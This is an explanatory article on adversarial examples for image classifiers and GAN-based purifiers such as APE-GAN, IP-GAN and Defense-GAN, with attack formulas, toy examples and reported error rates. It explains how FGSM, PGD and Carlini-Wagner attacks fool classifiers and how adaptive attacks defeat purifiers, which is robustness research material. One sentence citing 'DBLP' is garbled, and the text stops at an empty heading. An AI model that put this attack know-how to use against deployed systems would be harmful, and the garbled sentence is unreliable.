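# GAN-based purification of adversarial examples, and the adversarial noise it can leave behind

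## What is an adversarial example, and what must purification achieve?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and outputs a label such as "cat" or "7". An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, usually without a person noticing the change. One defence, adversarial purification, passes every image through a second network or procedure, the purifier, which tries to remove the alteration before the classifier receives the image. Several purifiers use generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method for training a network to produce realistic images. The classifier can still mislabel a purified image that looks clean and matches the unaltered original almost pixel for pixel.

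### How a small change flips a label

Here x is the clean image (a list of numbers, one per pixel, or three per pixel in colour), y is its correct label and c is the classifier. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of the same length. The result, x + δ, is an adversarial example if δ is small and c(x + δ) ≠ y. An untargeted attack is meant to produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack is meant to produce one the attacker chose beforehand.

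*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual ways to measure how small δ is. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same L2 norm as a tiny change to all of them. Neither norm is a perfect measure of what people see. Papers also use different units. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in image files and from 0 to 1 in most code, so limits of 8, 8/255 and 0.031 are the same.

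The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x + δ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

J is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Its gradient with respect to x shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the full ε in one step.

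A classifier computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ for a three-pixel picture and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The clean picture, x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.60), scores 1.00 − 1.20 + 0.60 = 0.40, so the classifier correctly answers "cat". To lower the score, an attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the one with a negative weight, so the signs of the changes are (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.10, the new picture, (0.40, 0.50, 0.50), scores 0.80 − 1.50 + 0.50 = −0.20, and the answer becomes "dog". This perturbation measures 0.10 in L∞ and about 0.17 in L2. Its direction matters as well as its size. Brightening all three pixels by 0.10 gives a perturbation of the same size in both norms, but the score stays at 0.40 because the weights add up to zero.

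The more pixels an image has, the less the attacker needs to change each one. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear score has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack moves the score by εmn. In the toy picture that is 0.10 × 2 × 3 = 0.60. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour images, has 3,072 values, so at the same average weight a change of about 0.0001 per value moves the score as far. Random noise of that size does almost nothing, because its contributions tend to cancel. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the attack to work, and their tests support this. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale made one network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits, though people could still read them easily.

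FGSM is fast but fairly crude. Iterative attacks take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient and clipping the result back inside the ε limit after each one. The standard iterative attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. It minimises the size of δ plus a penalty on the logits (the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities), and a setting κ controls how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others.

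### Changing the classifier, or putting something in front of it

One response is to change the classifier itself. In adversarial training, the designer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier their correct labels. Formally, the designer looks for weights that minimise the average over the training data of

max L(c(x + δ), y), taken over all δ within the limit ε,

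where L is the classification loss. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the FGSM error on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9% this way. The method is expensive, as Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) stress in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, because strong attacks are themselves iterative and training has to run them over and over. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, add that an adversarially trained classifier has almost no defence against kinds of attack that were absent from its training. They are proposing a purifier, so they have some interest in the comparison.

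Purification leaves the classifier's weights alone. The pipeline is

image → purifier g → classifier c → label

and the condition for success, in the notation of Lin and colleagues, is c(g(x + δ)) = c(x). The attraction is modularity: the owner of a finished classifier can add the purifier without retraining anything. Training the purifier may not even require access to the classifier, which is what Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) claim for their GAN purifier in *APE-GAN*.

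Nobody labels incoming images as attacked or clean, so the purifier has to process all of them, and it can cause the classifier to mislabel clean ones. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) therefore adds a second condition to the one above, c(g(x)) = c(x), which means that purifying a clean image must not change the label the classifier gives it. Both conditions compare the classifier's output after purification with its output on the original clean image, so a purifier can satisfy them even when the classifier was wrong about that image. Robust accuracy, the usual measure in experiments, is stricter in this respect because it is the share of attacked images that end up with the correct label.

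### The GAN game

A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator G to counterfeiters and the discriminator D to the police. The generator turns random noise z into an image G(z). The discriminator receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real training data. Training plays out this game:

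min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real images x in the first term and over noise z in the second. The discriminator raises the total by giving real images a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0. The generator affects only the second term, and lowers it by producing images that the discriminator rates as real. In practice, D trains for a step or so, then G trains for one. For any fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p is the density of real images and q that of generated ones. If the generator matches the real distribution exactly, this equals 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than guessing. The proof that training reaches this point assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and "Generative Adversarial Nets" notes that it does not cover the networks people actually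 train.

A purifier usually feeds the generator the attacked image instead of pure noise. GANs and adversarial examples share the word "adversarial" almost by coincidence. In a GAN it refers to the contest between two networks during training, while in an adversarial example it refers to an attack on a trained classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished the two but also noted a connection, which is that adversarial examples show a network can assign an image to a class with high confidence even when the image has none of the features a person would look for. A discriminator is also a network, so it may well rate an image as real while part of the perturbation remains.

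The formula also omits the label y, which a purifier needs. Nor does it tie the output to the particular image that the attacker altered, because x stands for real images in general. A generator could therefore do very well by this formula even if it turned every attacked image of a cat into a realistic photograph of a dog.

### Clean pixels, a plausible picture, the right label

Descriptions of purification tend to run several aims together. *DBLP* (2025), for example, *DBLP* (2025)

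 defines a purified image as one that closely approximates the clean image and also yields the correct classification. It is worth pulling three aims apart. Recovering the clean pixels means that g(x + δ) is close to x. Producing a plausible picture means that the output could pass for a real image, whichever image that may be. Restoring the correct label means that c(g(x + δ)) = y.

The three-pixel classifier is enough to show them separating. Suppose that in its tiny world a picture is plausible exactly when the third pixel is 0.10 brighter than the first. The clean cat was (0.50, 0.40, 0.60), and the purifier receives the attacked version, (0.40, 0.50, 0.50). Here are four outputs it might return:

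| Purifier's output | Largest pixel error | Plausible? | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.43, 0.47, 0.53) | 0.07 | yes | −0.02 | dog (wrong) |
| (0.80, 0.70, 0.90) | 0.30 | yes | 0.40 | cat (right) |
| (0.20, 0.60, 0.30) | 0.30 | yes | −1.10 | dog (wrong) |
| (1.00, 0.00, 1.00) | 0.50 | no | 3.00 | cat (right) |

The output in the top row is plausible and the closest to the clean picture, but it still gets the wrong label because the remaining perturbation points in the damaging direction. Brightening the whole cat by 0.30 produces a much larger pixel error but does no harm to the classification. The picture (0.20, 0.60, 0.30) is a believable dog unrelated to the original. Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in real diffusion models, another kind of image generator, which can return a high-quality image totally different from the input. The picture (1.00, 0.00, 1.00) doesn't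 resemble anything, but it has the highest cat score in the table.

The mismatch between pixel error and classifier accuracy also occurs on photographs, so it is not just a result of how the toy example was set up, with a purifier in the top row that removed only 30% of the perturbation. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) compared two pixel-trained denoisers. The one with the smaller pixel error left the classifier less accurate under attacks that ignored the denoiser.

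Exact recovery may be impossible, because, as Shi and colleagues observe, different clean images can lead to the same attacked image. The dog picture (0.30, 0.60, 0.40) is as far from (0.40, 0.50, 0.50) as the cat is, so the attacked pixels alone are not enough to determine which of the two was the source. Shi and colleagues therefore relax the aim and accept any output that stays within a bound of the input and has a low classification loss. A purifier in use cannot compute whether an output meets even this aim, because it has neither the true label nor the attacker's budget. Designers have to train or steer it with a substitute, such as closeness in pixels or a discriminator's rating, and hope that the classifier then assigns the correct label.

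### What the attacker knows

How well a purifier appears to work depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it. An oblivious attacker doesn't know the purifier exists and computes the perturbation against the classifier alone. A grey-box attacker knows the classifier and knows that a purifier is applied first, but does not have the purifier's parameters. An adaptive attacker targets the purifier and classifier together, typically with full access to both, and looks for the δ that maximises L(c(g(x + δ)), y). If the purifier is an ordinary differentiable network, the attacker can do this with standard PGD by treating the purifier and classifier as one network.

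Adversarial examples for one network often fool another, so an attacker with limited access to a target can compute them on a substitute and then send them to it. This is called a transfer attack. Purifiers can serve as substitutes too. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), images optimised against one purifier also worked against others.

Following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) draws similar distinctions for detectors, which are networks that flag adversarial examples without repairing them. It separates zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries. In one case, a detector for MNIST digits caught 98% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about it, but an attack that took the detector into account succeeded every time, with roughly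 10% more distortion.

The labels for attackers in this literature are easy to misread, especially in early papers. "White-box" should mean full access to the classifier and the defence, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses it that way, withholding only the random numbers that the defence draws at test time. Shen and colleagues use the term for an attacker with complete access to the target classifier and do not mention access to the purifier. Liao and colleagues use it in much the same way, but admit in a footnote that their white-box attacks should be called oblivious. Labels still vary in newer papers. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has the classifier but not the purifier, while *Keep It Real* (2025) uses "black-box" for an attacker who uses the classifier's gradients and does not know of the defence.

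Athalye and Carlini (2018) write in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful". Any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place, and many earlier defences had already passed the oblivious test. They had just used an adaptive attack to reduce the accuracy of a classifier behind Liao's denoiser to 0%. The oblivious test can still rule out weak purifiers, since a purifier that fails against an attacker unaware of it will also fail against one who knows about it.

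## How is a generator trained to remove perturbations?

The most direct way is to collect pairs of images, each an attacked image and its clean original, and train a network to turn the attacked version back into the clean one. APE-GAN ("adversarial perturbation elimination with GAN"), which Shen and colleagues published in 2017, works this way. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) divides purifiers into training-based methods, which need a prepared dataset, and diffusion-based methods, which can run without the original training data. APE-GAN is a training-based method.

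### Making the pairs

The clean images come from an ordinary training set. Shen and colleagues used all the training images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, plus 50,000 randomly chosen images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They made the attacked versions with FGSM, which requires only one gradient computation per image. The perturbation limit was ε = 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 8/255 for ImageNet.

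FGSM needs a gradient from a classifier, and Shen and colleagues do not name the one they used. Their claim that training needs no access to the target classifier could still be true if they used a substitute, because adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others. They also trained only one purifier per dataset and put it in front of three different classifiers for MNIST, three for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, which supports the claim.

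### The two networks

APE-GAN's generator takes the attacked image as input. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 it has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and output one map of responses per filter. The filters move two pixels at a time, so each layer halves the width and height. Two more layers each double the width and height, and the last one outputs pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image shrinks from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 to 8 × 8, then grows back through the same sizes. The ImageNet version has three shrinking layers and three growing ones.

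Whether the generator removes the perturbation depends mostly on the loss, because the architecture does not force it to discard anything. For a CIFAR-10 image, the middle layer is only 8 × 8 but has 128 maps, so it holds 8 × 8 × 128 = 8,192 numbers, compared with 3,072 in the image itself. Some detail may still be lost in downsampling, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

The discriminator is another convolutional network. It receives either a clean image or a purified one, without a class label, and outputs a single estimate of the probability that the image is clean.

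### What the generator's loss rewards

With g for the generator, D for the discriminator and x + δ for the attacked image, the generator's loss is

0.7 × (pixel loss) + 0.3 × (adversarial loss)

pixel loss = average over all pixels of (x − g(x + δ))²

adversarial loss = sum over the batch of [1 − log D(g(x + δ))]

The pixel loss is zero only when the purified image exactly matches the clean one. It therefore trains the generator to restore the particular picture that the attacker altered. A generator that turned attacked cats into realistic dogs would now have a high loss.

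Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* that networks trained with a squared-error loss alone tend to produce blurry textures, which can themselves lead to misclassification. The blur arises because, when several clean images could have produced the same attacked image, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their mean. The three-pixel classifier gives an extreme case, since the attacked picture (0.40, 0.50, 0.50) is the midpoint of the cat (0.50, 0.40, 0.60) and the dog (0.30, 0.60, 0.40). If the training set paired the attacked picture with each of them equally often, that midpoint would be the best output by squared error, so the generator would learn to leave the attacked picture unchanged.

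The adversarial loss pushes outputs towards images that look real. It falls as D, the discriminator's rating of the purified image, rises. The constant 1 has no effect on training, which leaves −log D. In the GAN game described earlier, the generator instead minimised log(1 − D). Both fall as D rises, but their gradients differ greatly when the discriminator easily detects purified images. If s is the discriminator's raw score before it becomes a probability, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, while the slope of −log D is −(1 − D). For a purified image with D = 0.01, the slopes are 0.01 and 0.99 in size, so the original form provides almost no gradient when the generator's outputs most need improving.

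Goodfellow and colleagues suggested this substitution in the original GAN paper. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes it as a heuristic meant only to keep the gradient strong for whichever network is losing. Most people use this version, and *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) argues that if only one of the two is called "standard", it should be this one.

The pixel loss has the larger weight, 0.7 against 0.3 for the adversarial loss, but the two terms are on very different scales. If the generator returned a CIFAR-10 image attacked at ε = 0.1 unchanged, the squared error would be at most 0.01, which contributes 0.007 after weighting. If the discriminator were undecided about that image, at D = 0.5, the adversarial term would contribute 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.21, leaving out the constant. Training follows gradients rather than values, so these figures do not settle which term matters more. Shen and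 colleagues report no experiment without the discriminator, so it is hard to say how much of APE-GAN's performance comes from the GAN and how much a plain denoiser would have achieved.

### A sign that looks wrong

The paper's formulas for the discriminator do not agree with each other. Shen and colleagues first state a min-max objective in which the discriminator maximises

E[log D(x)] − E[log D(g(x + δ))]

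This rewards high ratings for clean images and low ratings for purified ones, as it should. The loss they then print for the discriminator to minimise is

−Σ [log D(x) + log D(g(x + δ))]

Here the term for purified images has the opposite sign, so the loss falls when the discriminator rates purified images as clean. Take a discriminator that gives clean images 0.9 and purified ones 0.1. Its printed loss is 2.41 per pair of images. A useless discriminator that gives 0.9 to everything has a printed loss of only 0.21. The standard form is

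−Σ [log D(x) + log(1 − D(g(x + δ)))]

and it gives the useful discriminator 0.21 and the useless one 2.41.

As printed, the loss would train the discriminator to output 1 for every image. The slope −(1 − D) would then shrink to zero, leaving only the pixel loss to train the generator. The formula is probably a misprint, because the surrounding text describes a discriminator that learns to tell clean and purified images apart.

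Correcting the sign to match the min-max objective would still not give the standard loss. For an image with density p among clean images and q among purified ones, that objective is (p − q) log D. Where p is larger, the discriminator maximizes it by setting D = 1. Where q is larger, it increases without limit as D approaches 0. The optimum for the standard loss is D = p / (p + q), so a purified image for which q is only slightly larger than p gets a rating only slightly below 1/2.

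### Two generator updates for each discriminator update

Shen and colleagues first considered updating both networks once per batch. However, the discriminator tends to learn faster, since telling clean images from purified ones is easier than repairing an image. Its loss can fall to zero, leaving it little to learn from the generator's outputs. The researchers therefore update the generator twice per iteration so that it can keep up.

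The original GAN training procedure instead updates the discriminator one or more times per generator update. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator trained too much between discriminator updates may map many noise inputs to the same image. APE-GAN is probably less prone to this because the pixel loss gives each attacked image its own target.

Training is short by current standards. Shen and colleagues made two passes through the training images for MNIST, ten for CIFAR-10 and thirty for ImageNet. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with an initial learning rate of 0.0002.

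### The error rates

Shen and colleagues tested APE-GAN on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and on 10,000 ImageNet images. They computed every attack against the classifier alone, then passed the adversarial examples through APE-GAN, so the attacks were oblivious to the purifier. In *MagNet and “Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks”*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) later broke APE-GAN by attacking the purifier and classifier together.

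Besides FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks, the test included L-BFGS, DeepFool and JSMA. L-BFGS and DeepFool search for a perturbation with a small L2 norm, while JSMA repeatedly changes the most influential pixels. JSMA and the L0 version of the CW attack limit how many pixels change, but they can change those pixels by a large amount. Each cell below gives the classifier's error rate in per cent, first without APE-GAN and then with it.

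| Input | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 22.9 → 24.0 | 9.9 → 10.3 | 0.8 → 1.2 |
| FGSM (ε = 8/255, 0.1, 0.3) | 72.9 → 40.1 | 77.8 → 26.4 | 96.3 → 2.8 |
| L-BFGS | 93.3 → 42.9 | 92.7 → 19.9 | 93.4 → 2.2 |
| DeepFool | 98.4 → 45.9 | 98.3 → 19.2 | 97.1 → 2.2 |
| JSMA | 98.7 → 45.0 | 94.1 → 38.3 | 97.8 → 38.6 |
| CW-L0 | 100.0 → 29.4 | 100.0 → 46.9 | 100.0 → 27.0 |
| CW-L2 | 99.7 → 26.1 | 100.0 → 30.5 | 100.0 → 1.5 |
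| CW-L∞ | 100.0 → 27.0 | 100.0 → 32.2 | 100.0 → 1.2 |

APE-GAN raised the error rate on clean images by only 1.1 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.4 on the two smaller datasets, a good result given that all the generator's training inputs were attacked images. It also slightly reduced the errors caused by random noise, for example from 25.2% to 24.5% on ImageNet.

The rows are not directly comparable, because Shen and colleagues used different classifiers for different attacks. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the CW tests already mislabelled 20.2% of clean images, so its 30.5% error under CW-L2 is only about ten points higher. Under FGSM on ImageNet, the error drops from 72.9% to 40.1%, but the same classifier mislabels 24.0% of purified clean images. Roughly 16 points of extra error therefore remain, even though the generator trained on this attack.

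APE-GAN does better on ImageNet against CW-L2, usually considered the stronger attack, than against FGSM, probably because the CW attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works. Shen and colleagues ran CW-L2 with κ = 0, where the wrong class only has to score as high as the right one, so almost any further change to such an image can restore the correct classification. They mention that they had to store their adversarial examples as floating-point numbers, because rounding the pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file seriously degraded them. Low error under attacks this fragile is weak evidence that the generator has learned to remove perturbations in general.

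The generator is most clearly weak against JSMA, with error between 38% and 45% on all three datasets. Error on CW-L0 is slightly lower than on JSMA for MNIST, higher for CIFAR-10, and similar to the other CW attacks for ImageNet. JSMA and CW-L0 change a few pixels heavily, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by the same small amount, so training on FGSM gives the generator no examples of heavily altered pixels to repair. This would explain most of the results, but not the CW-L0 result on ImageNet.

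APE-GAN also does worse on perturbations larger than those used in training. On MNIST, where training used ε = 0.3, the error with APE-GAN was 0.8%, 1.1% and 2.8% for FGSM at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but 21.0% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, where training used ε = 0.1, the error rose from 26.4% at 0.1 to 45.2% at 0.2, 55.9% at 0.3 and 63.4% at 0.4. An ε of 0.4 is an extreme test, since it allows each value to change by 102 of the 255 brightness steps and the damage is easy to see. On ImageNet, where the limits were far smaller, the error rose only from 38.0% at 4/255 to 42.4% at 16/255.

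### Training on one kind of attack

Carlini and Wagner note that APE-GAN is trained only on FGSM examples, though Shen and colleagues say it resists a wide range of attacks. Zhou and colleagues argue that a defence trained on a fixed set of attacks overfits to them. When they ran APE-GAN on MNIST, the error rate was 8.76% under untargeted PGD and 36.49% under JSMA. The JSMA figure is close to the 38.6% in the original paper, so the weakness does not seem to be specific to one training run.

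Adversarially trained classifiers can have the same problem. In an appendix, Shen and colleagues report that adversarial training cut the CIFAR-10 error under the one-step FGSM attack at ε = 0.1 to 12.2%, compared with 26.4% for APE-GAN. A two-step version of the attack, with each step of size 0.1, raised the adversarially trained classifier's error to 72.6%, and putting APE-GAN in front of the classifier reduced that to 26.5%. On the one-step attack, however, adding APE-GAN raised the adversarially trained classifier's error from 12.2% to 23.7%.

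The obvious remedy is to train on more attacks. *Adversarial defenses via a mixture of generators* (2021) tested this by training several competing generators on three, five and nine attacks. Accuracy fell from three attacks to five, but did not change significantly from five to nine. Training each generator separately on a known attack type raised accuracy by about 10% in all three settings, but a defender in the real world does not know which attack produced an image.

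Zhou and colleagues tried to make purification independent of the type of attack. An encoder turns the attacked image into a list of features, and a decoder rebuilds a clean image from them. During training, an extra discriminator predicts from the features which of K attacks produced the image. The encoder is trained to make the discriminator output 1/K for every attack, which is what guessing would give. A further loss term pushes the features for each attack towards the same bell-shaped distribution, in case an unseen attack is quite unlike the ones in training. The decoder uses a pixel loss and an image discriminator, much as APE-GAN does. Zhou and colleagues report better protection than earlier defences against both unseen and adaptive attacks.

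### Estimating the perturbation instead of redrawing the image

APE-GAN's generator has to output the whole picture, including all the parts that were fine already. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Defense Method Based on Inverse Perturbation Fusing Generative Adversarial Network*, have the generator output only an estimate r of the perturbation. Their method, IP-GAN, subtracts it:

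purified image = (x + δ) − r

They call r an "inverse perturbation", although it approximates δ itself and is then subtracted from the image. If the generator outputs zeros, the image stays unchanged.

The generator's loss has three weighted terms. One is an adversarial loss in the original log(1 − D) form. Another is the mean squared difference between r and δ, which is equal to the familiar pixel loss because the purified image minus the clean image is x + δ − r − x = δ − r.

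The remaining term is the main difference from APE-GAN. Zhang and colleagues pass the purified image through the target classifier, whose weights they keep fixed, and penalise the generator when the classifier assigns a low probability to the correct label. In the three-pixel example, the true perturbation was (−0.10, +0.10, −0.10). An estimate of (−0.03, +0.03, −0.03) would produce the picture (0.43, 0.47, 0.53), which the classifier still scores at −0.02 and labels "dog". The label term trains the generator to remove a little more. It also makes purification less modular, because training now requires gradients from the classifier that the purifier will protect.

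Zhang and colleagues measured the share of successful adversarial examples that the classifier labels correctly after purification. Unlike robust accuracy, this measure excludes images on which the attack failed. They tested on MNIST and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, again with attacks on the classifier alone. Against gradient-based attacks on the ImageNet subset, IP-GAN recovered 86.48% to 95.32% of the images, depending on the classifier, while APE-GAN recovered 51.80% to 57.88%. Against optimisation-based attacks, the ranges were 90.25% to 97.99% for IP-GAN and 49.28% to 73.90% for APE-GAN.

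Zhang and colleagues credit the classifier's guidance for the improvement. That is plausible, but they do not test the label term separately from the switch to estimating perturbations. IP-GAN's lead over its closest competitor, GRIP-GAN, is also much smaller, at 0.25 to 6.42 percentage points on MNIST and 0.88 to 3.52 on the ImageNet subset. GRIP-GAN trains on clean images and random noise, without adversarial examples, so it is less clear how much the paired training contributed. Zhang and colleagues report no error rate for clean images after purification, and in their conclusion they list the treatment of clean images as something to improve.

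### What the losses leave out

APE-GAN's loss does not include the target classifier. Its pixel loss weights every pixel equally, whereas the three-pixel classifier multiplies the middle pixel by −3 and the last by 1. The mislabelled picture (0.43, 0.47, 0.53) has a squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.09 for the uniformly brightened cat, which the classifier labels correctly. An ideal discriminator would not distinguish between two plausible pictures, so APE-GAN's loss would be lower for the mislabelled one.

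IP-GAN's label term would penalise that mistake if it came up in training, but the term depends only on the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. A real classifier computes many layers of activations before that probability, and a purified image can get the right label during training while its activations still differ from those of the clean image. A representation loss adds a comparison of the two sets of activations, which neither APE-GAN nor IP-GAN makes.

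## Can a GAN replace the input with the nearest image it can generate?

APE-GAN and IP-GAN both feed the attacked image into a generator, so part of the perturbation can pass through the network into the output. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) does not feed the image into its generator, which turns short lists of random numbers into images, as in an ordinary GAN. The purifier searches for the list that generates the image closest to the input, then gives that generated image to the classifier in place of the original.

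### The search

Training requires only clean images, without adversarial examples or class labels. Samangouei and colleagues use a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that drops the logarithms from the usual GAN formula and is more stable to train. After training, the generator G stays fixed. Its input z, called the latent code, is a short list of numbers. The set of all images G can output is called its range.

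Let v be the incoming image, which equals x + δ if someone has attacked it and x if not. The purifier then does the following:

1. Draw R random latent codes (the "restarts").
2. Improve each code over L steps of gradient descent: z ← z − (step size) × ∇‖G(z) − v‖², with the gradient taken with respect to z.
3. Keep the code z* that gives the smallest squared error ‖G(z*) − v‖².
4. Pass G(z*) to the classifier.

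An appendix to the paper prints the descent step with a plus sign, which would make the error grow. The sign should be minus, as it is in the pseudocode of Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017). Their paper, *The Robust Manifold Defense*, independently proposed nearly the same method, called Invert and Classify, which also rejects an image if the nearest picture the search finds is still too far away.

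No input pixel reaches the classifier. The input image affects the result only through the error that the search minimises, so noise can get through only if the generator can produce it. Ilyas and colleagues expect that it mostly can't, because natural images occupy far fewer dimensions than noise does. In their experiments on photographs of faces, the latent code has 128 numbers and the image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288. If the images the generator can produce formed a flat 128-dimensional sheet, moving a noisy image to the nearest point on it would leave, on average, 128/12,288 (about 1%) of the squared size of random noise. An attacker's perturbation isn't random, though, and could lie largely along the sheet.

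This step projects the input onto the generator's range. Papers often call it projection onto the manifold of clean data, as *MANI-Pure* (2025) does, but the range matches that manifold only if training has gone perfectly. Samangouei and colleagues cite a result that the average distance from a clean image to the range shrinks to zero if the networks have enough capacity and training converges.

### One picture through the search

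A toy generator for the three-pixel pictures from earlier has a latent code made up of a brightness b and a switch. With the switch on "cat" it outputs (b, b − 0.10, b + 0.10), and with the switch on "dog" it outputs (b, b + 0.40, b + 0.10). Gradient descent can adjust the brightness but cannot flip the switch. The generator outputs the clean cat, (0.50, 0.40, 0.60), when the switch is on "cat" and b = 0.50. The purifier receives the attacked version, (0.40, 0.50, 0.50), which the classifier labels "dog".

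Suppose two restarts begin at b = 0.80, one on each side of the switch, with a step size of 0.1. On the cat side, the brightness moves from 0.80 to 0.60, 0.52 and 0.49, and settles at 0.467. On the dog side, it moves to 0.50 and 0.38, and settles at 0.30.

| Restart | Final picture | Squared error | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat side | (0.467, 0.367, 0.567) | 0.027 | 0.40 | cat |
| Dog side | (0.300, 0.700, 0.400) | 0.060 | −1.10 | dog |

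The purifier keeps the cat, and the classifier labels it correctly. Every pixel of its output is 0.033 darker than in the clean picture, because an overall change in brightness is the only part of the perturbation that the generator can reproduce on the cat side. If the purifier had used only one restart, and that restart had begun on the dog side, it would have returned a dog.

A real generator has no switch, but its error has many local minima, and the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches. Samangouei and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST, using a transfer attack with FGSM at ε = 0.3. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for a target classifier that they trained on the purifier's reconstructions.

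| Restarts R | Steps L | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70.4 | 53.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 95.2 | 82.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 98.1 | 89.6 |
| 20 | 100 | 99.7 | 94.6 |
| 10 | 25 | 92.7 | 79.6 |
| 10 | 400 | 98.7 | 93.3 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 99.6 | 90.8 |

With one restart, the classifier gets nearly a third of the clean digits wrong.

### Accuracy under attack

The main experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, which the classifiers sorted by gender). In the transfer attacks, the attacker trained a substitute classifier on 150 images of its own and on synthetic images labelled by querying the target. In the full-access attacks, the attacker knew the classifier, the purifier and the random starting codes. Each range below covers four classifiers, all trained on reconstructions, with L = 200 and R = 10 (R =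 2 for CelebA). FGSM used ε = 0.3 throughout.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy without purifier (%) | Accuracy with Defense-GAN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, transferred FGSM | 21.3–80.5 | 88.4–93.6 |
| MNIST, full-access FGSM | 2.2–33.1 | 95.6–98.9 |
| MNIST, full-access CW-L2 | 3.2–14.1 | 91.6–98.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, transferred FGSM | 20.7–51.3 | 37.2–58.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, full-access FGSM | 8.2–13.9 | 62.9–89.6 |
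| CelebA, full-access FGSM | 4.6–10.0 | 91.4–92.6 |
| CelebA, full-access CW-L2 | 4.4–6.6 | 74.7–82.1 |

The full-access results look too good. One of the Fashion-MNIST classifiers kept 87.9% accuracy under full-access FGSM, but only 58.6% and 47.9% when the attack used images transferred from two substitute models. An attacker with full access could always send the transferred images instead, so full access should never leave the classifier more accurate. The full-access attacks probably failed to get useful gradients through the search, and a later adaptive attack evaded Defense-GAN on many images. The transfer results are probably more informative, even though the attacker knew less.

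Samangouei and colleagues compared Defense-GAN with adversarial training on FGSM at the same ε, and the results on Fashion-MNIST were mixed. Adversarial training was better for three of the four classifiers, with 50.9% to 77.9% accuracy against 40.1% to 58.6% for Defense-GAN. On the fourth, it was worse, with 26.2% to 31.8% against 37.2% to 49.4%. Defense-GAN's advantage is that it does not require guessing the attack in advance, whereas adversarial training on FGSM left accuracy on MNIST at only 1.0% to 28.0% under CW-L2.

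### Time per image

APE-GAN purifies an image in one pass through a network. Defense-GAN has to run an optimisation for every image, and with 200 steps and 10 restarts this took about 0.68 seconds per MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image on a single graphics card. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 images takes almost two hours. The extra restarts add little time because they run in parallel (with a single restart, an image took 0.54 seconds), but the steps have to run one after another.

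A better starting point reduces the number of search steps. *Invert and Defend* (2019) trains an encoder, a network that estimates the latent code directly from the image, and starts the search from that estimate. AE-GAN+sr, another GAN purifier, also uses an encoder to reduce the computation the search needs.

Replacing the search with the encoder would be faster still, but it would make the purifier an ordinary differentiable network again. Ilyas and colleagues trained an encoder like this to replace the search when computing attacks. They could easily attack the encoder, generator and classifier together, but the resulting images usually failed against the full search.

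### Matching the attacked pixels

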